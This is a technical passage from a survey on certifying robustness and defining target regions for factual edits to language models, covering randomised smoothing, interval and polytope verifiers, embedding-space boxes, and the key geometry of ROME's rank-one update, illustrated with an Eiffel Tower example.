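Randomised smoothing makes many random variants of the input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer, without tracing anything through the layers. SAFER, a 2020 method, draws its variants from the synonym lists. According to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), smoothing suits large models better because it doesn't depend on a model's internal design.

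Masking, another way to make the variants, shows why the vote is stable. Keep $s$ of a prompt's $n$ words at random and hide the rest. If somebody has changed $d$ words, the probability that the mask hides all of them is $\binom{n-d}{s}/\binom{n}{s}$, and in that case the model receives exactly the same input as before. The frequency of any answer can therefore differ between the two prompts by at most

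$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

If the mask keeps three of ten words, changing one word gives $\Delta = 0.3$. If more than 80% of the masked copies produce "Rome", then "Rome" keeps its majority after any single change. Changing two words gives $\Delta \approx 0.53$, and then even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that "Rome" keeps its majority.

The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can run every masked copy, so the frequency is estimated from a sample. At the usual confidence level of 99.9%, the chance that sampling error produces a false certificate for a given prompt is at most 1 in 1,000. A correct certificate covers every member of the region, not just 99.9% of them. It applies only to the voting version of the model, so deploying the edited model without the vote loses the guarantee.

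Zhao and colleagues combined the two techniques in CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing). A small convolutional network turns the sentence into a vector, and the network is shallow enough for IBP to bound how far any allowed substitution moves that vector. CISS then adds random Gaussian noise to the vector, and BERT classifies many noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a frequency of at least $p$, no shift smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the winning label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.99$, this distance is 2.33. CISS certifies the sentence if IBP's bound is smaller than this distance.

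| Method | Certified accuracy, Yelp | Certified accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| IBP with a shallow network | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| IBP with BERT | none | none |
| SAFER | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS | 90.58% | 76.45% |

These figures use Jia and colleagues' word lists without the language-model filter, and each certificate took 30,000 noisy samples. The result was a real advance for classifiers, but CISS adds a specially trained network in front of BERT, which goes well beyond editing a model.

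### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Interval-style methods still target small networks. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound both the slope of the output and its curvature. If $M$ and $T$ hold the largest possible first and second derivatives, shifting the input by $\delta$ changes output $i$ by at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

They report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than bounding the slope alone. They derive the bounds for convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, but not for transformers.

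*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to large language models. It hides random words, fills the gaps with synonyms, discards variants whose embeddings fall outside the largest cluster, and takes a vote over the rest. Its bound is the masking bound multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how well the refilling preserves meaning. This bound seems to have a problem. The masking argument works because hiding a changed word removes every trace of it, but a synonym filled in for the hidden word still depends on that word. If "polite" has replaced "thoughtful", the refilled texts will differ even when the mask hides that position, and the frequencies could then differ by more than $\Delta$. *CluCERT* also shortens each text to its most important words and counts changes in the shortened version, so its radius doesn't directly describe changes to what a user typed.

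Most of this work certifies a classifier's label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which concerns tampering with training data, explains that generated text is harder to certify because changing one token alters the distribution of all later tokens, and because a classifier's certificate counts every deviation from the original token as a failure. The logit gap for "Rome" avoids both problems only because the answer is a single token.

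### Regions that allow insertions and deletions

A substitution set can't contain a longer or shorter sentence, but a region based on edit distance can. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, and the region can include every text within distance $r$ of the prompt. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses this region for single-character edits and takes a positive logit gap as its condition.

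*RS-Del* (2023) certifies edit distance by smoothing with random deletions. If each token disappears with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and an answer wins with frequency $\mu$, its frequency anywhere within distance $r$ is at least

$$\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$$

For $\mu = 0.99$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, an answer keeps its majority through six edits. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.5$, it can lose its majority after one. A large radius therefore requires a model that still gives the right answer when nine in ten input tokens are deleted.

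Certifying every text within a given edit distance is feasible for long documents. *CERT-ED* (2024) did this for text classification with a fixed deletion rate, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with the length of the text. On four classification tasks with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, *AdaptDel* increased the average certified radius by over 50% and the median number of texts in the certified region by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) builds on the same type of certificate, with tighter versions for a single kind of edit.

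For a factual edit, the approach cannot certify even a radius of one. Suppose the model answers "Rome" only if the word "Eiffel" is not deleted. Then $\mu$ is at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}$, and the lower bound for one edit is at most zero at any deletion rate. Masking fails in the same way, because the chance of keeping "Eiffel" is exactly the $\Delta$ for one changed word. A better proof would not help, because replacing "Eiffel" with "CN" turns the prompt into a question about a different tower, which the edited model should answer differently. A model could be certified at this radius only if it ignored which tower the prompt names.

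### Do substituted texts keep their meaning?

A region defined by word substitutions is right only if the substitution lists exclude unsuitable replacements. Jia and colleagues tested treating all neighbouring words as interchangeable. Chains of neighbours linked 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Allowing only neighbours of the original word prevents these chains, but a single swap can still go wrong. In experiments by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, one variant changed "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution".

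Human judgements depend heavily on the question asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues against asking whether two texts are similar, because people may say yes whenever only a few words differ. It recommends asking whether the change preserves the meaning, and requiring an average score of at least 4 out of 5 for a valid change. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked crowdworkers a similar question about word pairs, both on their own and in context, and the workers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning.

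Word substitutions do better in studies that ask about sentiment. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85% of 100 original texts, and for 71% of the altered texts that an attack had found. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that readers classified altered IMDB reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. Its similarity ratings contain some noise, since workers gave pairs of identical IMDB reviews an average of 4.13 instead of 5. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) likewise defines a valid change as one that preserves the class label.

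A factual edit needs word swaps that preserve a sentence's meaning, and preserving its label isn't enough. Jia and colleagues give the example of replacing "best" with "better", which leaves a film review positive. But replacing "tallest" with "taller" in a question about the tallest tower in Rome changes the question. Errors also accumulate. If each swap preserved the meaning 85% of the time, independently of the others, three swaps would preserve it 61% of the time and ten swaps 20%. Attack algorithms search for swaps that fool a model, so their output may be worse than a typical member of the region. But the edited model must give the new answer for every member of a target region, including those produced by bad swaps.

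### Which rephrasings of the Eiffel Tower prompt are in the region?

The table compares the 216-prompt region with edit distance, counted in whole words from the same starting prompt.

| Prompt | In the substitution set? | Edits needed | Should the answer be "Rome"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The renowned Eiffel Tower is situated in the town of | yes | 3 | yes |
| The famous Eiffel Tower is located in the capital of | yes | 1 | no, "Italy" |
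| The famous Eiffel Tower is located in | no | 3 | yes |
| The famous Eiffel Tower is not located in the city of | no | 1 | no |
| The famous CN Tower is located in the city of | no | 1 | no, "Toronto" |
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | no | 8 | yes |

"Capital" is generally a reasonable substitute for "city", but not before "of" in this prompt. It appears in 36 of the 216 members, so a proof over the whole region would certify the wrong answer in one case in six. A person could read the three lists of five words in a minute and remove it. The substitution set correctly leaves out the negated prompt and the CN Tower, while an edit-distance region that includes the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" would have to include both. With eight edits allowed, that region would also contain every ten-word sentence that shares any two words with the original in the same positions.

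The subject of the edit is the hardest part to vary. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 of the 50,000 words had no neighbours, and a name like "Eiffel" has no real synonyms. Other ways of referring to the tower, such as "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built", use a different number of words, so a list of word-for-word substitutions can't produce them.

An editor can include some of the omitted inputs by writing several starting prompts, including questions and descriptions of the tower, and building a substitution set around each. Twenty prompts with 216 variants each would take 4,320 runs of the model, which is few enough to check exhaustively. The region would still contain only the sentence structures and descriptions the editor thought of.

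## Can the region be a ball or box in embedding space?

A substitution set contains only the replacements that somebody listed. A region of vectors needs no list, because the editor picks a radius and takes every vector within that distance of the prompt. For an embedding $\hat{x}$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, this region is the ε-ball:

$$B(\hat{x}, \varepsilon) = \{x : \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \le \varepsilon\}$$

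The distance measure determines the region's shape. Straight-line distance gives a round ball. If the distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, the region is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, called an ε-cube.

The vector $\hat{x}$ can be one of the language model's own token embeddings. The region is then a ball around each of one or more of the prompt's token vectors, and the edit works on the region if $\mathrm{gap}_{\text{Rome}} > 0$ for every combination of vectors in the balls. Alternatively, $\hat{x}$ can be a single vector that a separate model, called a sentence encoder, computes from the whole prompt. A small classifier then labels this vector. A proof over a ball in the encoder's space applies to the classifier and doesn't directly establish anything about the language model's answers.

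### The maximal safe radius

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied the largest $\varepsilon$ for which a classifier gives every point in the $\varepsilon$-ball around a text's word vectors the same label as the original text. Computing this maximal safe radius exactly is NP-hard, so they computed lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they used linear bounds on each layer to prove that the label can't change within some smaller radius. For the upper bound, they searched for word replacements that change the label, since the radius can't exceed the distance to any such text.

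In their illustration, the word "odd" lies inside the proven radius around "strange", so that swap can't change the label. "Timeless" lies between the two bounds, so the method can't determine whether swapping it in would change the label.

They tested convolutional and recurrent networks. For some film reviews, the lower bound was larger than the diameter of the embedding space, which proves that replacing any one word with any other leaves the label unchanged. That is plausible for a long review. An editor making a factual edit shouldn't want the largest possible radius, as the CN Tower prompt shows.

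Using the maximal safe radius to define a target region is also circular. The safe ball by definition contains only inputs for which the model already gives the wanted answer, whereas the region for an edit must be chosen beforehand on the basis of meaning.

### What transformer verifiers can handle in 2026

The products inside attention, which defeated interval bounds on BERT, are also the main difficulty for more precise verifiers. Suppose that $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Their product then has two simple upper bounds:

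$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$$

When both variables lie between 0 and 1, these reduce to $xy \le x$ and $xy \le y$. At $x = 1$, $y = 0$, the product is 0, which matches the bound $y$, while the bound $x$ gives 1. At $x = 0$, $y = 1$, the product is again 0, but now the bound $x$ matches it and the bound $y$ gives 1.

A standard verifier from 2020 always used the same one of the two bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents BuFFeT, a method that mixes them. In the example, BuFFeT uses $xy \le (1-\alpha)x + \alpha y$, with a separate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each product. It then adjusts each $\alpha$ by gradient descent until the provable lower bound on the logit gap rises above zero.

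Liu and colleagues tested small models that choose between two labels, namely sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and the four-layer TinyBERT. Each task put a ball around a single word of the sentence. With six layers, BuFFeT proved radii up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 verifier did, but with one layer there was little difference. BuFFeT's six-layer searches on SST took an average of 974 seconds, compared with 11 for the older method.

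Larger models can be verified if the region is tiny. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) represent the region by a shape whose equations track how the quantities in attention depend on one another, which interval bounds ignore. Many of their certificates concern the inside of the model, for example whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token. They also report verifying GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from input to output, which they believe nobody had done for a model that size.

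On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases. Each case took about 2,700 seconds. GPT-J, the model in the Eiffel Tower demonstration, is about 17 times larger.

Beyond the first layer, the certificates depend on an estimate of the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues obtain the estimate by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A certificate that uses the sampled estimate is a proof only if the safety factor was large enough. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, and they also give a formula that bounds the error without sampling, though more loosely.

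### A ball can contain only the original prompt

A language model has one input embedding for each entry in its vocabulary, and no text corresponds to the space between them. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the token at some position of the prompt. If

$$\varepsilon < \min_{t' \neq t} \lVert e_{t'} - e_t \rVert$$

then the ball around $e_t$ contains no other token. If this holds at every position, the region contains infinitely many vectors but only one prompt, the one the editor started with.

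Zhang and colleagues measured these distances in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT with 30,522 tokens. The closest pair of tokens was 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106. Their cubes had a radius of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3–7% of the smallest distance. A cube of that size around any token contains no other token, and the radius would have to be about 50 times larger to include even one alternative to a typical token. So for text, a proof over such a cube establishes no more than running the model once on the original prompt.

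A second experiment compared the cube with a region that does contain text. For each of three sets of five paraphrases, it checked two attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer over a cube of radius 0.002 and over the polytope with the five paraphrases as its corners. On the cube, both heads passed every test, including the one for attending most to the same token. On the polytopes, one head passed that test 43% to 57% of the time and the other 0% to 57%.

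Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that their formulation also suits audio and images, where the inputs are continuous. For text, they suggest running their verifier on boxes drawn around meaningful words.

Enlarging the ball doesn't solve the problem. *LLaCO* (2026) includes measurements of the input embeddings of eight current models, among them Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The average cosine between two tokens' vectors was between 0.016 and 0.030, where 0 means that the vectors are perpendicular and 1 that they point the same way. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, and a few tokens had closer neighbours. Two vectors of length $r$ with cosine $c$ are

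$$r\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

apart, which is about $1.4r$ for these averages. If the vectors have similar lengths, most of the vocabulary therefore lies at roughly the same distance from any given token. A growing ball would take in a few neighbours and then, over a narrow range of radii, nearly every other token.

The few near neighbours may not be good substitutes either. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) lists "farness" as the fifth-nearest word to "fairness" in an embedding from GPT-4. Balls of any radius around tokens also can't include a prompt with a different number of tokens, because the number of vectors is fixed.

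### Verifiability and generalisability

A sentence encoder removes the restriction on length because it turns every sentence into a vector of the same size. Its designers also train it to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues tested regions in such a space on two tasks in which a chatbot must recognise a kind of question. The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask whether the speaker is a machine or come close enough to be counted as asking. The other dataset has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 non-medical ones. The classifier is a two-layer network that takes a 30-dimensional vector derived from the encoder.

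For regions $S_1, \ldots, S_l$ with intended labels $c_1, \ldots, c_l$, verifiability is the share that a verifier can prove:

$$\text{verifiability} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathcal{V}(N, S_i, c_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is 1 if the verifier proves that the classifier $N$ gives label $c_i$ to every point of $S_i$, and 0 otherwise. Generalisability is the share of a test set of embedded sentences $V$ that falls inside at least one region:

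$$\text{generalisability} = \frac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \cdots \cup S_l)|}{|V|}$$

To build $V$, they automatically altered the sentences of the target class by inserting, deleting or swapping letters, repeating or reordering words, and changing verb tenses. For the medical queries they also used Polyjuice, a program that rewrites whole sentences. This gave 144,500 test sentences for R-U-A-Robot and 11,209 for the medical data.

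The table gives their results with ERAN, a verifier that bounds the network's output approximately, for four ways of drawing the regions.

| Region | Robot: verifiability | Robot: generalisability | Medical: verifiability | Medical: generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube around each sentence, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
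| One large box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |
| Box around each sentence and its variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes are easy to verify, but on the medical data they contain only 10 of the 11,209 test sentences. Cubes ten times as wide contain 3,194, but the verifier succeeds on only 5% of these cubes. An editor who looked at verifiability alone would choose the small cubes, so Casadio and colleagues argue that verification papers should always report generalisability as well.

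Generalisability measures coverage less well than its name suggests, because the test sentences are variants of the sentences around which the regions were drawn, and most differ by a typing error or a changed word. The score doesn't measure how many new ways of asking the question fall inside the regions. The formula also counts sentences in every region, including regions that the verifier failed to prove. On R-U-A-Robot, 47.67% of the test sentences lie in the boxes in the last row, but 98% of those boxes have no guarantee.

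### Boxes around rephrasings

The last row of the table replaces a fixed radius with examples. For each sentence, Casadio and colleagues generate variants, embed them all, and take the smallest box that contains the vectors. If $X_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of variant $i$, the box runs in each dimension from

$$a_j = \min_i X_{ij} \quad \text{to} \quad b_j = \max_i X_{ij}$$

They call this a semantic subspace. Jia and colleagues drew the same kind of box around the vectors of interchangeable words, with a separate box for each word position. In a semantic subspace, each point represents a whole sentence, so the variants can differ in length and structure.

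An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how the box can fail. The editor supplies the first four sentences below.

| Sentence | Vector | Belongs? | In the box? | In the rotated box? | In the convex hull? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | (2, 3) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of | (3, 2) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
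| Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower? | (4, 4) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in | (1.5, 3.5) | no | yes | no | no |
| The architect of the Eiffel Tower was | (1.5, 2.2) | no | yes | yes | no |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, fly to | (4.5, 4.5) | yes | no | no | no |

The box runs from 1 to 4 in both coordinates, so its area is 9. The four paraphrases lie along the diagonal, so most of the box is far from any of them, and two sentences with other meanings fall in a corner that contains no paraphrases. A cube centered on the first sentence works less well, because it already includes the sentence about the architect at a radius of 1.2 but doesn't include the nearest paraphrase until the radius is 2.

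Rotating the box can exclude some unwanted sentences. Casadio and colleagues choose its axes using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation that finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. Here the new axes are the diagonals, and the rotated box contains the points with $|x_2 - x_1| \le 1$ and $2 \le x_1 + x_2 \le 8$. It has an area of 6 and leaves out the negated sentence. The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the four points, has an area of 3 and leaves out both unwanted sentences.

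They also have an algorithm that shrinks the box to remove known unwanted sentences. For each one, it moves one face of the box just past the sentence, choosing the dimension that loses the fewest wanted sentences. In the example, removing the architect sentence from the rotated box also removes either "The Eiffel Tower is in" or "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", whichever face moves. The algorithm can remove only the unwanted sentences it is given, so variants of them may remain inside. If the classifier correctly labels those variants as unwanted, no verifier can prove that it gives the wanted label throughout the box.

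### The cost of a closer fit

The hull fits best, but constructing it in many dimensions takes a lot of computation. Casadio and colleagues compare it with the box and with the zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments to a central point, so that its sides can slant. The table below shows how the computation needed to construct each shape grows for $p$ points or segments in $m$ dimensions. The last column applies the formulas to seven points in the classifier's 30 dimensions.

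| Shape | Growth of cost | $p = 7$, $m = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | $p^{m/2}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Zonotope | $m \cdot p$ | 210 |
| Box | $m$ | 30 |

The formula for the hull gives the computation needed to find its flat faces. With only seven points, we can skip this step and describe any point in the hull as an average of the seven, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid the computation in this way for the polytopes they drew around five paraphrases. The practical obstacle is that the most precise verifiers Casadio and colleagues used accept only boxes.

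The verifier mattered as much as the shape. On the medical boxes, with a classifier trained for the purpose, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% and Marabou proved 82.24%. CORA, which is less precise but, unlike the other two, accepts zonotopes, proved 29.10% of the boxes and 55.73% of the zonotopes.

### Size or shape?

The boxes around variants did better than the cubes partly because they are a suitable size. A cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of 0.1 and a volume of $0.1^{30} = 10^{-30}$, and a cube with ε = 0.005 has a volume of $10^{-60}$. The boxes for R-U-A-Robot have an average volume of $1.28 \times 10^{-30}$, close to that of the larger cubes. At this size, the boxes contained 47.67% of the test sentences and the cubes 38.47%. Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes and 1.79% of the cubes.

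On the medical data, the boxes are about 200 times as large as the cubes but contain only 28 more test sentences. Marabou proved 61.57% of the boxes and 37.96% of the cubes. Larger regions are normally harder to prove, so shape has its own effect. Casadio and colleagues conclude that size and shape both contribute. Together, the R-U-A-Robot boxes fill only about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ of the space spanned by the training sentences, which makes the 47.67% more impressive than it first looks.

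Most of the remaining gain came from searching each box for the point that the classifier handled worst and training on that point. This raised Marabou's rate for the R-U-A-Robot boxes built from word changes from 11.69% to 45.12%. Adding the variants to the training data as ordinary examples left it between 11% and 14%. Training on the worst points takes little compute for a network with one hidden layer, but for the language model itself it would amount to retraining.

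### Proven boxes with the wrong sentences inside

A verifier proves that the classifier gives one label throughout a box. Whether every sentence in the box deserves that label depends on the encoder and on the program that wrote the variants, and either can fail. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. A box drawn around the answers includes this one, so a successful proof would guarantee the wrong label for it.

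They call it an embedding error when a sentence from another class lands in a verified region, and they want papers to report the rate of such errors alongside verifiability and generalisability. The generalisability formula gives such a rate if $V$ contains embedded sentences from the other class.

This test is too lenient for factual edits because it only catches sentences that change class. Vicuna also turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "Will I be contagious for long?" Both are medical queries, so the pair produces no embedding error. But an edit that changed the first answer to "ten days" should not make the model say "ten days" in reply to the second. The word-level changes have the same weakness. One of them adds a negation, which doesn't change the class of a question about being a robot. Casadio and colleagues dropped it for the medical data because it made the labels ambiguous.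 The box is built to contain the changed sentences, so adding a negation to the Eiffel Tower prompt would put "The Eiffel Tower is not in" inside it.

Training on the boxes can also spread the label well beyond them. On R-U-A-Robot with the smallest encoder, it raised the share of identity questions that the classifier recognised from 91.3% to 98.6%, but lowered the share of flagged sentences that were identity questions from 95.7% to 85.0%. With a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-based encoder, whose boxes are more than 50 orders of magnitude larger, the second share fell from 96.7% to 60.2%. If half the test sentences were identity questions, as in the whole dataset, this classifier also flagged about two-thirds of the others.

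Casadio and colleagues can tolerate such mistakes because their classifier is a safety filter, and a chatbot that discloses too often is merely annoying. If the same classifier decided when to apply the Eiffel Tower edit, each mistake would apply the edit to an unrelated question.

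## Which hidden activations does a weight edit affect?

An editor chooses a ball or a substitution set before making the edit. Changing the model's weights then determines another region, the set of hidden activations on which the new weights produce different outputs from the old ones. For ROME, the method behind the Eiffel Tower demonstration, this region has a short and exact description, but it is hard to work out which prompts produce activations in it.

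### Every prompt becomes a list of fixed keys

The MLP in each layer contains two weight matrices. The first, together with an activation function, turns the hidden activation at a token position into a longer vector $k$, the key. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into the MLP's output, $Wk$. ROME changes only $W$, in one layer. No earlier step depends on $W$, so the edit leaves a prompt's keys in that layer unchanged, and $Wk$ is exactly linear in $W$. WARP relied on this property near the end of a classifier. It holds at any depth for the output of $W$, but not for the model's final scores.

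A prompt has one key per token position. ROME targets the last token of the edited subject, which is "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". In GPT-type models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the key at "Tower" depends only on the text up to that word. "The Eiffel Tower is in", "The Eiffel Tower is not in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" therefore have the same key there, and the edit changes the MLP's output at that position by the same amount in all three. Only the first prompt should be completed with "Rome", so later layers have to process the three differently. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" has different words before the name, so its key at "Tower" is different.

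To allow for such differences, ROME places $M$ random pieces of text $x_j$ before the subject $h$ and averages the resulting keys:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} k(x_j + h)$$

It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes "Rome" likely after the edited prompt. It also penalizes changes to the model's prediction after "The Eiffel Tower is a", because the edit should not change what kind of thing the tower is.

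### How much of the change each key receives

ROME's update, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, write it, is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the keys of a sample of Wikipedia text, and it records how large keys usually are in each direction. Multiplying the new matrix by any key $k$ gives

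$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \rho(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \rho(k) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit adds the same vector to the output for every key $k$, scaled by a fraction $\rho(k)$ that equals 1 at $k_*$. Yan and colleagues call the numerator of $\rho(k)$ the whitened similarity of $k$ and $k_*$.

Take keys with two coordinates, $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and $k_* = (2, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5, 1)$, the denominator is 2, and

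$$\rho(k) = 0.25\,k_1 + 0.5\,k_2$$

The keys (2, 0.6), (1, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (−1, 0.5) receive 0.8, 0.75, 0.3 and 0 of the change. The keys that receive at least 0.6 satisfy $0.25k_1 + 0.5k_2 \ge 0.6$, so they fill one side of a straight line. In more dimensions, the boundary is flat and the region is a half-space. The region is unbounded, so (4, 0) and (0, 2) both receive the full change although neither is close to $k_*$. Keys with a fraction between −0.05 and 0.05 lie in a slab between two parallel boundaries, where the edit does almost nothing. For keys with a fraction below −0.05, the edit pushes the output the opposite way.

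*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that every row of the update is a multiple of $k_*^\top C^{-1}$. Anyone with both versions of $W$ can therefore find the direction of these boundaries.

Proofs about this region are almost free. Within distance $\varepsilon$ of $k_*$, the fraction differs from 1 by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert C^{-1}k_*\rVert}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

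For $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in the example, $\rho$ stays between 0.89 and 1.11. The formula is just as easy to compute for a ball in 10,000 dimensions. Polytopes are also easy, because $\rho$ is linear and so only the corners need checking. But a polytope around the keys of ten paraphrases is unlikely to contain any other prompt's key, so a proof that covers the whole polytope adds little to checking the ten keys.

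### Why the update divides by C

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that, of all the updates that produce $v_*$ at $k_*$, ROME's adds the least variance to the layer's output, assuming that keys follow a normal distribution with covariance $C$. The factor $C^{-1}$ achieves this by discounting directions in which every key is large. Without it, the key (−1, 0.5) would receive −0.3 instead of 0, and the mean squared fraction over typical keys would be 0.68 instead of 0.5.

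In general, the mean of $\rho^2$ over the sample behind $C$ is

$$\frac{1}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The denominator is the key's leverage score, which measures how unusual the key is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ManiEdit* that the minimum disturbance needed to move a key's output by a given amount is inversely proportional to this score. Editing a subject with an unusual key therefore requires less disturbance than making the same-sized change for a subject whose key resembles those of ordinary text.

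The average leverage score over the sample equals the number of dimensions. Keys in LLaMA-2-7B have 11,008 dimensions, so for a subject with average leverage, the root-mean-square fraction is about 0.01, and at most 0.9% of the sample's tokens can receive more than a tenth of the change. This bound applies to ordinary text and doesn't require the normal assumption. However, it still allows an average of four or five such tokens per 512-token document, and each passes an altered output to the layers above. These tokens may also be the ones an editor cares about most, such as the names of similar subjects.

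### When the fraction is large enough

Yan and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful edit. Let $w_t$ and $w_{t_*}$ be the vectors with which the model scores the old and the new answer, and let $\beta = k^\top C^{-1}k_*$ be the whitened similarity. They assume that the edited MLP affects the prediction only through one attention layer, which multiplies its output by a matrix $W_V$. For every key $k_s$ that expresses the edited fact, they require

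$$\beta_s \ge \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\lVert (w_{t_*} - w_t)^\top W_V\rVert\,\lVert v_*\rVert}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the old answer's lead before the edit and $\epsilon_2$ is the lead that the new answer should have afterwards. For every unrelated key $k_o$, whose own answer leads the new one by $\epsilon_3$, they require

$$|\beta_o| \le \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \lVert w - w_{t_*}\rVert\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,\lVert v_*\rVert}$$

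A key below the bound on $\beta_s$ cannot produce the new answer even if $v_*$ points in the best possible direction, and a key above it may still fail. A key within the bound on $\beta_o$ is safe, though one outside it may be safe too. Under the assumptions, meeting both bounds therefore protects the unrelated facts but does not prove that the edit works.

Yan and colleagues make strong assumptions. They study edits to layer 5 of the 32-layer LLaMA-2 and use a single attention layer to represent all the others, arguing that this direct path matters most. Their formula also scales $v_*$ by $\beta$, whereas ROME's update divides by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, so $\rho$ is the quantity that matters. They do divide by this term when they measure how similar the keys of rephrased subjects are.

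Using $\rho$ in place of $\beta$ shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose that the full change raises the logit gap for "Rome" by $G = 10$, and that "Paris" led by 6 before the edit. "Rome" then wins wherever $\rho$ is above 0.6. If another prompt's correct answer leads "Rome" by 5, the edit breaks that answer wherever $\rho$ is above 0.5. Now suppose that the key (0.4, 0.4), with a fraction of 0.3, belongs to a rephrasing of the Eiffel Tower prompt, and that (1, 1), with 0.75, belongs to a prompt about the CN Tower. With the same leads, the rephrasing needs $G$ to be above 20, and the CN Tower prompt needs it to be below 6.7. No choice of $v_*$ satisfies both, because the positions of the keys give the CN Tower prompt a larger fraction of the change than the rephrasing.

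### Where the keys of real prompts lie

To find out how often this happens, Yan and colleagues took 100 CounterFact records and compared keys in layer 5 of LLaMA-2. They asked GPT-4o mini for ten rephrasings of each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", made ten random orderings of the subject's tokens, and put 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt. The original subject scores 1.0 for similarity. Rephrasing or shuffling it generally lowered the score to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding the unrelated text lowered it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9.

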